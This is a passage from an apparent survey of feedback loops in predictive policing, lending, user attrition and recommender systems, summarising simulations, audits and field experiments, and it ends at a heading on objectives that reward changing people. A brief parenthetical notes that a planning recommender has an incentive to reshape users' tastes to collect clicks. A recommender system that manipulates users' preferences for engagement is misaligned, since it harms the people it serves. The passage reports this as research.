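If each area starts with 100 records and the officer makes one visit a day, B's share takes almost 370 years to rise from 50% to 60%. A force making 100 visits a day would reach 60% in under four years. So a runaway feedback loop that is certain in theory may be too slow to matter in a small department with long records.

Discarding old records speeds up the feedback loop because new records then make up more of the total. In their Oakland simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of vanishing every day. With estimated rates of 3.69 drug crimes a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, the simulation converged on sending every patrol to the first. They report similar results when balls never vanish, but the model's average growth rates imply that the first area's share of patrols would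 then rise more slowly, to about 70% by day 1,000 instead of more than 90%.

### How residents' reports limit the runaway

Police also learn about crime from residents, who can report it whether or not an officer visits. Let $x$ be the share of patrols that go to A, and give equal weight to reports and to officers' discoveries. With the Oakland rates, A's new records are proportional to $3.69(1+x)$ and B's to $2.82(2-x)$. The allocation is stable when A's share of the new records equals its share of the patrols:

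$$x = \frac{3.69(1+x)}{3.69(1+x) + 2.82(2-x)}$$

This simplifies to $0.87x^2 + 5.64x - 3.69 = 0$, whose only root between 0 and 1 is 0.599. A has 56.7% of the crime, so the loop sends it about three percentage points too many patrols. The same calculation with other weights gives:

| Weight on officers' discoveries | Share of records that come from patrols | Patrols sent to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56.7% |
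| 0.5 | 34% | 59.9% |
| 0.75 | 61% | 65.7% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 77.6% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 96.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

As Ensign and colleagues emphasise, reports reduce the distortion without removing it. Still, the table shows a large difference between a system that learns mostly from reports and one that learns mostly from patrols. The risk is greatest for offences such as drug possession, which usually have no victim to call the police, and much smaller for burglary.

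But reports can also introduce bias. Suppose B's residents report only half as many of their crimes as the model assumed. With equal weights, A's share of patrols rises to 76%. Most of this error does not come from the loop, since a system that used reports alone would still send A 72%. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of bias in a simulation of Bogotá based on surveys of crime victims. Districts where victims seldom reported crimes got fewer predicted hotspots whatever their true crime rates, even though the simulation included no feedback from patrols. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, advises care with differences in reporting, even in systems that use only reported crimes.

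### Weighting records by the chance of observing them

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding records of the crimes officers discover, in proportion to how often officers patrol each area. If 90% of patrols go to area A and 10% go to area B, an analyst drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. Suppose each visit to either area has a 10% chance of discovering a crime. Out of 1,000 visits, the 900 to A produce 90 records on average and the 100 to B produce 10. The analyst then keeps 9 records from each area.

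A less wasteful version keeps every record but weights it by dividing by the probability of a visit to its area. A's 90 records then count as 90/0.9 = 100, and B's 10 count as 10/0.1 = 100. This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which statisticians developed in 1952 for surveys that sample some people more often than others. Residents' reports don't need this correction, because in this model they don't depend on where the officers go.

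In simulation, the correction brought the urn to the right shares. Ensign and colleagues also applied it to PredPol, a commercial program that ranks small areas by predicted crime, by filtering the program's inputs without changing its code. PredPol's predictions remained noisy, but they then fluctuated around the correct shares.

The correction works only if every area has some chance of a visit. The officer in the urn model chooses at random, but a department using PredPol sends officers to the areas at the top of its ranking. An area that never makes the list has a visit probability of zero, so there are no observations from it to weight. The department would have to send some patrols to lower-ranked areas at random, a form of exploration. Even then, if an area gets only 1% of the patrols, each crime discovered there counts as 100, so its estimated crime rate would swing widely. Ensign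 and colleagues expect their solution to extend to many areas, but note that the much smaller probabilities might cause technical difficulties.

The weights also correct only for where officers go. If officers search more people per visit in A than in B, they will discover a larger share of A's crime, and the weights won't remove that difference from the data. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail once discoveries and reports no longer reflect the true crime rate.

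### Simulations with Oakland and invented cities

The Oakland figures came from an earlier study, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). They combined a national survey of drug use with a synthetic population of the city, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland. Drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

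Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. The simulated patrols didn't change the records, so this result involved no feedback and shows only what an algorithm does with biased starting data.

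The study tested the loop separately by adding 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent police. Over the year, the predicted crime rate in targeted places rose relative to everywhere else, and by more than it did without the added crimes. But the 20% was an assumption, and a loop is especially likely when the input is drug arrests. The Markup (2021), an American news outlet, points out that the study did not use predictions that PredPol had given to a police force.

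*Bias in Algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, used simulations to study which conditions produce a runaway. Two districts had equal crime rates, but 20% of patrols started in one and 80% in the other. When patrols were assigned in proportion to recorded crime, the split stayed at 20 to 80, as the urn model would suggest. When a naive Bayes classifier, a simple machine-learning model, assigned them, it sent every patrol to the second district after about 40 weeks.

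Even from an equal start, the classifier eventually sent all patrols to one district. It was the first district in five of the ten runs and the second in the other five, and the shift took from 75 weeks to more than 400. FRA attributes this to machine-learning models amplifying chance differences.

Its second simulation covered 25 neighbourhoods and used an algorithm like PredPol's, modelled on earthquake aftershocks, that raises a place's predicted risk after each crime there. The simulated police concentrated on a fixed number of top-ranked neighbourhoods. Five of the 25 started with 50% more recorded crime than the rest, although the true rates were equal. Within a year, the predictions for those five had risen and the others had fallen. Predictions for the top neighbourhoods also became too high when the starting records were accurate, so the loop could begin without biased data.

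High and equal reporting rates made runaways less likely. Large differences in reporting rates between districts could send most patrols to the one with less crime, and so could differences in how visible crime was to officers. Regularization, which limits extreme predictions, had some success, while correcting historical data alone did little. FRA cautions that its simulations were fully automated, whereas real police forces have people who can question a prediction. FRA also assumed that a visit made the police five times as likely to detect a crime, which built a strong feedback loop into the simulations.

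### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known field evidence comes from a randomized trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The map came at random from either PredPol's algorithm or a human crime analyst, and officers didn't know which.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests on days with and without the algorithm and found no significant difference in the shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested (p = 0.70). Total arrests in each division were similar or slightly lower on algorithm days.

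Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the higher crime rate in the boxes the algorithm chose. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, disclosed that they were co-founders and directors of PredPol. Random assignment partly protects the comparison from bias, but independent replication would be more persuasive. The study also covered only arrests, which made up about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, so it could have missed a change in stops or searches.

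A more important limitation is that comparing software with analysts can't reveal a long-run loop. The test switched between the software's maps and the analysts' maps from day to day, but crimes recorded on either kind of day went into the same history. If patrols gradually distorted that history, both groups would have been affected. Analysts also look at past crime when deciding where to send officers, so they may create a similar loop. Each division's test lasted only five to eight months.

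The trial shows that the choice of input data matters. The algorithm predicted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report, whereas Lum and Isaac's simulation used drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted if a department switches to arrests or to offences that police have discretion over.

### Patrols that prevent crime

The urn model assumes that a patrol discovers crime without deterring it. If a patrol prevents a burglary, less crime is recorded in the area, predicted crime there falls, and later patrols go elsewhere, which makes a balancing loop.

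*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) measured both effects in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. On 20 November 2019, PredPol added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes it used to choose boxes there. The program kept calculating boxes the old way but stopped sending them to officers. This created a comparison group of places with similar predicted risk that officers weren't told to patrol.

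When officers received the boxes, serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes in each shift, or nearly 30%. It also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so the crime doesn't seem to have moved into neighboring boxes. Recorded traffic incidents appeared to rise, though this result was only marginally significant. Reports of shots fired roughly doubled, rising by about 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, perhaps because officers were close enough to hear the shots.

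Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the algorithm uses. An algorithm that uses burglaries would tend to move patrols away from places where they had worked, while one that uses traffic offences would tend to send them back to the same places. In this jurisdiction the algorithm used serious crimes and reports of shots fired. The fall in serious crimes was about six times the rise in reports of shots fired, so the loop was probably balancing overall.

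A balancing loop can still do harm. The algorithm may withdraw patrols from a place that is safe only because of them, and crime may then return. It also does not guarantee equal treatment. In Jabri's study, arrests for serious violence fell significantly among white people but not among Black people, and there was suggestive evidence that traffic arrests of Black people rose. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so these are the effects of sending them the boxes, whether or not they patrolled them.

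### Software and older police methods

Police forces focused on high-crime areas long before they had PredPol. In the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe argued that an algorithm should be compared with what police already do, such as a sergeant sending extra officers to places with a bad reputation.

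Semsar and colleagues made this kind of comparison by simulating 300 days of patrols on Baltimore's crime records from 2019. They used PredPol and two versions of ordinary hotspot mapping, one based on the past month and one on a longer history that began with a year of records. They tried eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any of it.

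PredPol detected the largest share of crime on average in seven of the eight settings and usually had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods. But under PredPol, inequality between individual neighbourhoods grew over time in all eight settings, compared with six under the one-month map and three under the longer one. This fits the urn model, in which a longer memory slows runaway feedback. Semsar and colleagues warn that the ranking could change in a longer simulation.

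The direction of the bias also varied with the crimes included. PredPol increasingly favoured Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but shifted towards white ones in most settings when it used records of all crimes. Amplification sometimes paused or reversed when the pattern of reported crime changed. Like Ensign and colleagues, Semsar and colleagues assumed that patrols don't deter crime, and they treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of the city's crime.

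Real predictions show large disparities too. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods PredPol targeted and those it didn't, based on more than 5.9 million predictions for dozens of American police forces. But unequal reporting, past enforcement or real differences in crime could each produce this pattern without a feedback loop. To show a loop, researchers would need to find that the patrols increased the disparities.

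A prediction also can't create a feedback loop if it has little effect on what police do or record. Ratcliffe described a Philadelphia experiment in which marked police cars in predicted areas cut property crime by 31%, but this was only three crimes in three months. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* describes the evidence for commercial tools more generally as weak. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after their inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. A 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, found that almost none matched a reported crime.

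Stand-alone products of this kind have since declined. R Street Institute reports that SoundThinking, a police technology company, absorbed the clients of PredPol's successor and now includes prediction in a larger set of products. This bundling will make feedback loops harder to study, because outsiders can't easily tell which decisions a prediction influenced.

### Rejected applicants

The problem is worse for lenders and employers, because they have no equivalent of residents' reports. A bank can't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid unless another lender made the loan and shared the record. Likewise, as FRA notes, a hiring model can learn only from the performance of people the firm hired.

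Weighting by the probability of observation doesn't help if the lender has a strict cutoff, because applicants who miss it have no chance of a loan. Credit analysts therefore often use "reject inference", which means estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding them to the training data with those estimates.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) describes a cautious way to do this. The method first filters the refused applicants, then scores them with logistic regression, a simple model that, unlike those based on decision trees, can extrapolate beyond the kinds of people the lender has accepted. It labels the applicants with the lowest predicted risk as good borrowers and those with the highest as bad ones, and leaves the rest unlabeled. It adds more bad examples than good to the training data, then trains a different type of model on the result to reduce the risk of amplifying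 the first model's errors.

These precautions make the guesses safer, but the guesses are still not observations. In the example at the start of this section, the lender wrongly believed that a group had a 12% default rate. A model fitted to the same small sample would probably label the group's refused applicants to match that belief. Adding thousands of these labels would make the error look better supported.

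The lender could find out by approving some of those applicants at random. If their true default rate is 8%, a sample of 400 loans will usually show a rate between about 5% and 11%, which would cast serious doubt on a rate of 12%. About 32 of the loans would default. A lender that avoids these losses may be acting sensibly in any one year, but it will keep turning away good customers without knowing it.

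### Users who leave

In lending and policing, the organisation decides whom to observe, but in other systems people remove themselves from the data. Badly served users leave, and the developer then has less data on people like them. Pagan and colleagues classify this as a sampling loop.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) shows that ordinary retraining can cause this even with unlimited data. Its example has two groups of equal size and a classifier that is fair at first. In each round, people leave at a rate equal to their group's error rate. A model that minimises average error does slightly better by favouring one group, so the other group shrinks and its errors count for less in the next average. After 500 rounds, hardly any of the data came from the second group.

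Suppose that 1,000 people from each of two groups join a service every month, and that the share who leave equals the error rate. A group with error rate $e$ then settles at $1{,}000/e$ members. The developer can choose among three models:

| Model | Error in group A | Error in group B | Eventual size of A | Eventual size of B | Average error per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10% |
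| 2 | 5% | 14% | 20,000 | 7,143 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 4% | 16% | 25,000 | 6,250 | 6.4% |

The service starts with model 1, which has an average error of 10%. While the groups are equal in size, model 2 has the lowest average, at 9.5%, and model 3 would only match model 1, so the developer switches to model 2. Once model 2 has changed the sizes of the groups, model 3 has the lowest average, at 7.2%, and the developer switches to that. By the end, the average has fallen to 6.4%, while group B's error rate has risen from 10% to 16% and its share of users has dropped from half to a fifth. The average error improves steadily, partly because many of the people the service served badly have left.

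## Recommender systems and changing tastes

Users may leave a system that serves them badly, but the interests of those who stay can also change. A recommender system learns from clicks on the items it has shown, which creates two feedback loops. In the first, the system shows more of what a person has clicked on and less of everything else, so the selection narrows even if the person's interests stay the same. In the second, people's interests change in response to what they see.

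Suppose a viewer would click on 60% of cooking videos and 50% of football videos. A site that always shows the kind of video the viewer is more likely to click on will fill the feed with cooking, and soon the viewer's recent history will contain nothing else. If the viewer's tastes are fixed, they will still click on half of any football videos the site offers later. But if months of cooking videos have reduced that share to 30%, restoring the old mix won't immediately restore the old behaviour. The site's operators can't tell which has happened until they show the viewer some football videos again.

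*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa et al., 2019) calls the narrowing selection of recommendations a "filter bubble" and the change in users' interests an "echo chamber". Other writers often use the two terms interchangeably.

### How interest can run to an extreme

Jiang and colleagues give each user a level of interest $\mu$ in each item, where an item can also be a whole category, such as football. Interest is positive for things the user likes and negative for things they dislike. In their simulation, a user who sees an item clicks on it with probability

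$$\varphi(\mu) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}$$

The probability of a click, $\varphi(\mu)$, is 50% when the user's interest $\mu$ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3. Clicking raises the user's interest in the item by $\delta$, and not clicking lowers it by the same amount, so interest changes by an average of $\delta(2\varphi(\mu) - 1)$ each time the item appears.

If $\delta$ is positive, the average change has the same sign as the interest, so the loop is reinforcing. With $\delta = 0.01$, an interest of 1 rises by about 0.0046 per showing. Ignoring chance, it takes about 280 showings to reach 3. An interest of −1 falls to −3 at the same speed, because the user keeps ignoring the item and likes it less each time.

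Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of runaway, which they call degeneracy. Let $\|\mu_t - \mu_0\|$ be the distance between the user's interests at step $t$ and at the start, taken over all items. Interests are weakly degenerate if this distance eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later shrinks again:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \|\mu_t - \mu_0\| = \infty$$

They are strongly degenerate if the distance eventually exceeds every bound and stays above it, so that its ordinary limit is infinite. Both conditions must hold with probability 1.

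For an item that the system keeps showing forever, weak degeneracy requires little more than a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that the size of single steps be limited and that interest, once far enough from zero, move further away by at least some fixed amount on average.

The conditions for weak degeneracy are too easy to meet for it to count as a runaway. A stable loop with a gain of 0.5 and normally distributed random errors meets them, because errors of any size eventually occur. Yet such a loop strays more than six standard deviations from its stable point only about once in 500 million rounds. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people usually mean by a runaway, and it depends on interest reinforcing itself even when it is already high.

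### Why accurate recommendations can speed it up

A greedy recommender always shows the items it predicts the user will like most. Jiang and colleagues argue that such a recommender produces the fastest runaway when its estimates are perfectly accurate. The items whose appeal grows fastest eventually become the user's favourites. From then on, the recommender keeps showing them, and each showing increases their appeal further. A less accurate system sometimes shows other items instead, so the runaway is slower.

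This argument assumes that the fastest-growing items reach the top. They may not, because an item can't grow if the system never shows it.

In the simulation, five recommenders each chose five items per step from a pool of 100. Starting interests were random numbers between −1 and 1, and each item had its own random $\delta$ between −0.01 and 0.01. A separate test added new items over time.

| Recommender | What it shows | Speed of runaway, fixed pool | Pool growth that stopped the runaway |
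|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | items with the largest $\delta$ | fastest | none tested |
| Oracle | items the user currently likes most | second | none tested |
| Thompson sampling | items with the highest click rates, drawn at random from its current beliefs | third | linear |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | unseen items first, then those with the highest plausible click rates | fourth | slower than linear |
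| Random | any five items | slowest | slower than linear |

So the accurate greedy recommender, the Oracle, came second. It settled on items that were popular early, while the Optimal Oracle went straight to those that would grow most. (The Optimal Oracle also collects the most clicks in the long run, which gives a system that plans ahead an incentive to change its users.)

When Jiang and colleagues added small random errors to the Oracle's ranking, the runaway sped up because the system found items in which interest grew faster. Larger errors slowed it down. Even fully random recommendations changed people's interests, but each item appeared only about 250 times over 5,000 steps, so interest in it could change by about 2.5 at most. Interest in an item shown at every step could grow by up to 50. Random exploration slows a runaway by spreading recommendations across more items, but it doesn't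 change how people respond to them.

A larger pool lets the system spread its showings over more items. If the pool grows more slowly than the number of showings, the average item appears more and more often, so the system can't cap how often it shows each one. A system that shows five items per step and caps each at 100 showings needs a new item every 20 steps. UCB and random choice stopped the runaway when the pool grew from 100 to about 600 items over 10,000 steps. Thompson sampling needed the pool to grow to about 50,000 items. Neither Oracle stopped the runaway at any growth rate, because new items help only if the system shows them.

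It is also unclear what counts as a new item. A video site constantly receives new uploads, but if people are interested in football rather than in particular matches, even a million new football videos add no new items to the pool.

### Boredom and ceilings

A model in which clicking always increases interest leaves out boredom. Jiang and colleagues' simulation includes some, although they don't describe it that way. About half of the items have a negative $\delta$, so a click lowers interest and a non-click raises it. Interest in these items drifts back towards zero, although Jiang and colleagues say that it runs to infinity for every item. The recommendations still narrowed to five self-reinforcing items under every system except random choice. A system that ranks by interest drops the items that bore the user and keeps the rest, so a runaway can still happen if a few items never become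 boring.

The simulation can't show whether people eventually get bored of everything. In a simpler version of the model, each showing changes interest $\mu$ by $k\mu + b$. The loop gain is then $1 + k$, so interest settles only if $k$ is between −2 and 0. If $k = -0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, for example, it settles at 2, where the user clicks 88% of the time. Jiang and colleagues had no data on real users' values of $k$, and they acknowledge that nobody can observe interests directly.

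A ceiling on interest makes less difference than boredom does. If interest can't exceed some maximum, Jiang and colleagues count getting arbitrarily close to it as degeneracy. The click rate can't exceed 100% anyway, and at an interest of 5 the user already clicks 99.3% of the time, so a further rise to 50 would barely change how often they click. In practice, the runaway would end in lock-in, with the user clicking on the same few things every time.

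### Preference amplification at Facebook

Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, but most recommenders use a person's reaction to one item to predict their reaction to similar ones. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues criticised this assumption in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) and built a model around matrix factorization, a common method that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives a score $s$. The system predicts that the user will like the item with probability $\varphi(s)$ and recommends high-scoring items more often.

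The user's true probability of liking the item differs slightly from the prediction:

$$\text{true probability} = \varphi(s) + \gamma\,\alpha(s)\,r(s), \qquad r(s) = 2.33\,s\,e^{-s^2}$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to recommendations, and $\alpha(s)$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. For positive scores, $\alpha(s) = 1 - \varphi(s)$. The drift $r(s)$ is largest for mild preferences and shrinks for strong ones. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a user who gives an item a score of 0.7 has a predicted probability of 67% and a true probability of 83%. At a score of 2, the probabilities are 88.1% and 88.6%.

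Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, on average, each update increases the magnitude of the user's vector of numbers. This holds if the user is at least slightly sensitive and not completely indifferent to begin with, and if the items vary in every feature the system uses. The system would stop updating only at complete indifference, and any preference moves it away from that point.

The result follows closely from the assumption that users' reactions are always slightly stronger than the latest prediction, so the predictions always lag behind. Users are keener than predicted on items with positive scores and cooler on items with negative ones. The proof does not establish how fast amplification happens. It never formally ends, but it becomes negligible once opinions are firm. In a case with one feature, one item and a learning rate of 1, a score of 0.7 rises by 0.17 in one round, a score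 of 2 by 0.005, and a score of 3 by 0.00002.

In simulations, a more selective recommender always concentrated faster on items that matched the user's initial preferences. The user's preferences shifted more slowly under the more selective system when the items were artificial, but faster when the simulations used film and song ratings. The simulated system also found rare content and promoted it to users who showed an interest in it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the items. It reached the rare items through ordinary items similar to them.

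Kalimeris and colleagues then ran a live experiment on Facebook's video recommendations. They chose users for whom more than 25% of the videos seen in a week were likely to contain borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, while a control group of the same size kept the normal ranking. Over three weeks, the treated users saw less and less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

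The experiment's three weeks were long enough to detect a change in engagement, but it didn't measure whether users' tastes had changed. If the recommender had made these users want more borderline content, cutting it should have reduced their engagement, at least at first. Engagement rose instead, which fits better with a system that had overestimated how much of this content they wanted. The result is evidence of the first loop but not direct evidence of the second.

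### Users who become more alike

Recommendations can narrow what people consume even if their tastes never change. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and every user consumed one item. Users knew about 98% of an item's value to them before choosing, but its position in the list also affected their choice. Second place carried 57% of the weight of first place, and tenth place carried 16%.

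The clicks therefore reflected both tastes and rankings, so a system that treats them as a measure of taste alone is training on confounded data. Chaney and colleagues compared two ways of training. In one, users chose from new items for 50 steps, the system trained once, and its recommendations ran for another 50 steps. In the other, the system started after ten steps and retrained at each of the remaining 90. They tested four ordinary recommenders against random recommendations and an ideal system that knew every user's true tastes, and averaged the results over ten simulated worlds.

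Chaney and colleagues measured homogenization as the overlap between two users' histories, the number of items both had consumed divided by the number at least one had consumed. If two people have each watched 50 videos and share 10, their overlap is 10/90, or 11%. Some overlap is good, because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that the same users would have under the ideal system.

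When the recommenders were trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, the excess similarity kept growing under all four ordinary recommenders, without a matching gain in how much users valued what they consumed. Ranking by overall popularity made randomly paired users the most alike, and matching items to users' profiles made them the least alike. Users who got less value from the system tended to be more homogenized.

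Retraining may not explain the whole difference. The system that trained once learned from 50 steps of choices made without recommendations, while the retrained system had only ten such steps. A fairer test would give both systems the same number. Chaney and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that reweighting the data could both reduce homogenization and increase the value users received.

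Chaney and colleagues suggest that a system can cause both homogenization and polarization when it relies too heavily on a crude picture of its users. Users all become more alike if the system puts them in one group. If it divides them into two, the members of each group become more alike, while the groups may grow further apart.

### Audits of YouTube

Researchers can study the first loop on a real platform with bots that watch videos and record what the site recommends next. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 such bots for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each bot watched 100 videos from one part of the political spectrum for 30 seconds each, then followed up to 20 successive recommendations.

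The recommendations matched the bots' politics. The first video on the homepage was very left-wing for 58% of the very left-wing bots and very right-wing for 65.5% of the very right-wing ones. As the bots followed the recommendations, very right-wing recommendations to the very right-wing bots rose by 37%, but there was no similar rise on the left. On a scale from −1 to 1, the videos' average slant hardly became more extreme, moving from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left and from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right. Channels that earlier researchers had classed as extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic supplied a growing share of recommendations, though never more than 2.5%. About a third of the bots encountered at least one such channel.

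These figures don't show how much of the slant comes from YouTube, since a partisan viewer might choose even more partisan videos without any recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) tested this. For each real person studied, four bots watched the first 60 videos in that person's history. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average, and the gap was largest for people who watched the most far-right videos. Recommendations also didn't become more extreme over the 60 videos.

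In a second test, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to moderate ones. The recommendations beside the video lost their far-right slant after about 30 moderate videos, but a few far-right videos remained on the homepage even after 90.

The two audits are compatible. YouTube can recommend videos that match a viewer's politics, and those videos can still be less partisan than the ones its most partisan viewers choose. But both audits used bots, which have no tastes to change, so neither can detect the second loop. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between a person's viewing and the recommendations as that person's own preference. They would do so even if years of recommendations had created the preference. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019.

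Records of real people over longer periods give mixed evidence. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed users for many months and found that their consumption of radical videos didn't rise on average. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which the films that people saw recommended and chose to rate became less diverse over time. Without a comparison group, such records can't show whether recommendations changed people's tastes or people would have settled into those tastes anyway.

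A political lean in a platform's recommendations isn't evidence of a feedback loop. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports a Republican skew in the videos TikTok recommended to bots, but a fixed preference in the ranking could produce a skew even if the system learned nothing from users.

### Experiments on people's attitudes

To detect the second loop, researchers have to change what people see and then measure the effect on them. Chaney and Stewart later helped to do this with YouTube videos in four experiments, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The experiments involved 8,883 people and used a site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and the site offered four more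 after each one. For some people, three of the four took the same side as the video just watched, while others got two from each side.

The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos among those that liberals chose to watch by 6 percentage points, and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. But they had little effect on opinions. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, most effects were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates in one of the three experiments. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level, and this made no detectable difference to their opinions.

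The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 from a single session, which averaged 23 minutes, but they can't rule out a smaller effect that accumulates over many sessions. If each session moved opinions by 0.001 and the change were permanent, 100 sessions would move them by 0.1. If half of the accumulated change faded before the next session, the total would never exceed 0.002. The long-term effect therefore depends heavily on how much of each change people retain, which a single-session experiment can't measure. Liu and colleagues also note that they could have missed effects on a small, susceptible group.

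During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These people used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes over up to three months.

However, switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on these views, even though three times as many users had started on the algorithmic feed.

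Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. The algorithm led some users to follow conservative activists, and users generally kept following the same accounts after it was switched off. A chronological feed can therefore keep showing posts from accounts that users followed because of past recommendations. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

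This is the clearest field evidence that a deployed feed algorithm can change people's views, but it doesn't show that views run to extremes. The algorithm gave conservative posts an extra boost for both Democrats and other users, so part of the shift came from a boost common to both groups rather than from each person's own preferences feeding back. Party loyalty and hostility between parties didn't change. The study detected a shift within seven weeks but couldn't show whether the shift would continue, level off or fade.

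Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest of these experiments. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The five alternative rankings included one that promoted constructive posts and another that added news from reliable sources. Together, they reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap in warmth people felt toward their own party and the other party fell by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, a small change but equal to about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence.

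Six months gives users time to adjust, so this experiment could detect effects that a short session would miss. It shows that changing the ranking can slightly change attitudes, which is one link in the second loop. But because it compared alternative rankings with the platforms' usual ones, it doesn't establish that the usual ranking makes people more hostile with every round of retraining.

### Why simulations and field studies disagree

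The simulations predict that interests will become extreme and that retraining will keep making people's consumption more alike. Field studies have found recommendations that match users' leanings, changes in what people watch and some small changes in attitudes, but no runaway feedback. The most direct explanation is that the simulations assume users respond in ways that would cause it. In Jiang and colleagues' model, users never tire of some items, and in Kalimeris and colleagues' model, users' likes and dislikes are always slightly stronger than predicted. Neither model includes friends, news or work, which could make interests less extreme.

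The number of recommendations may also explain part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues' simulated users saw 25,000 recommendations, while Liu and colleagues' participants watched five videos. With a $\delta$ of 0.01, five showings could raise an interest from 1 to at most 1.05, and the chance of a click from 73% to at most 74%. An experiment that short would probably miss the effect even if the model were right. The months-long studies are stronger evidence against a rapid runaway, though they can't rule out a slow one.

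Simulations and experiments also measure different outcomes. Simulations track interest in items, while most experiments measure political attitudes, which may be harder to change. Someone could watch far more political videos without changing their mind about the minimum wage. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment that was closer to the simulations and had a result closer to theirs. Rankings that combined personalization with a reward for engagement increased the polarization of audiences and their consumption of ideologically extreme material. This was a controlled experiment, not a test on a working platform, so it shows that such a loop can form among real people but not how often it does.

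Field experiments could also miss feedback through content creators. If creators learn that angry posts get more attention, they may write more of them, and everyone on the platform, including the control group, will see the result. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this point about the Meta study. This matters because the same paper found that posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking left readers with a worse view of their political opponents than posts from a chronological feed did. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people barely changes creators' incentives.

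## Objectives that reward changing people

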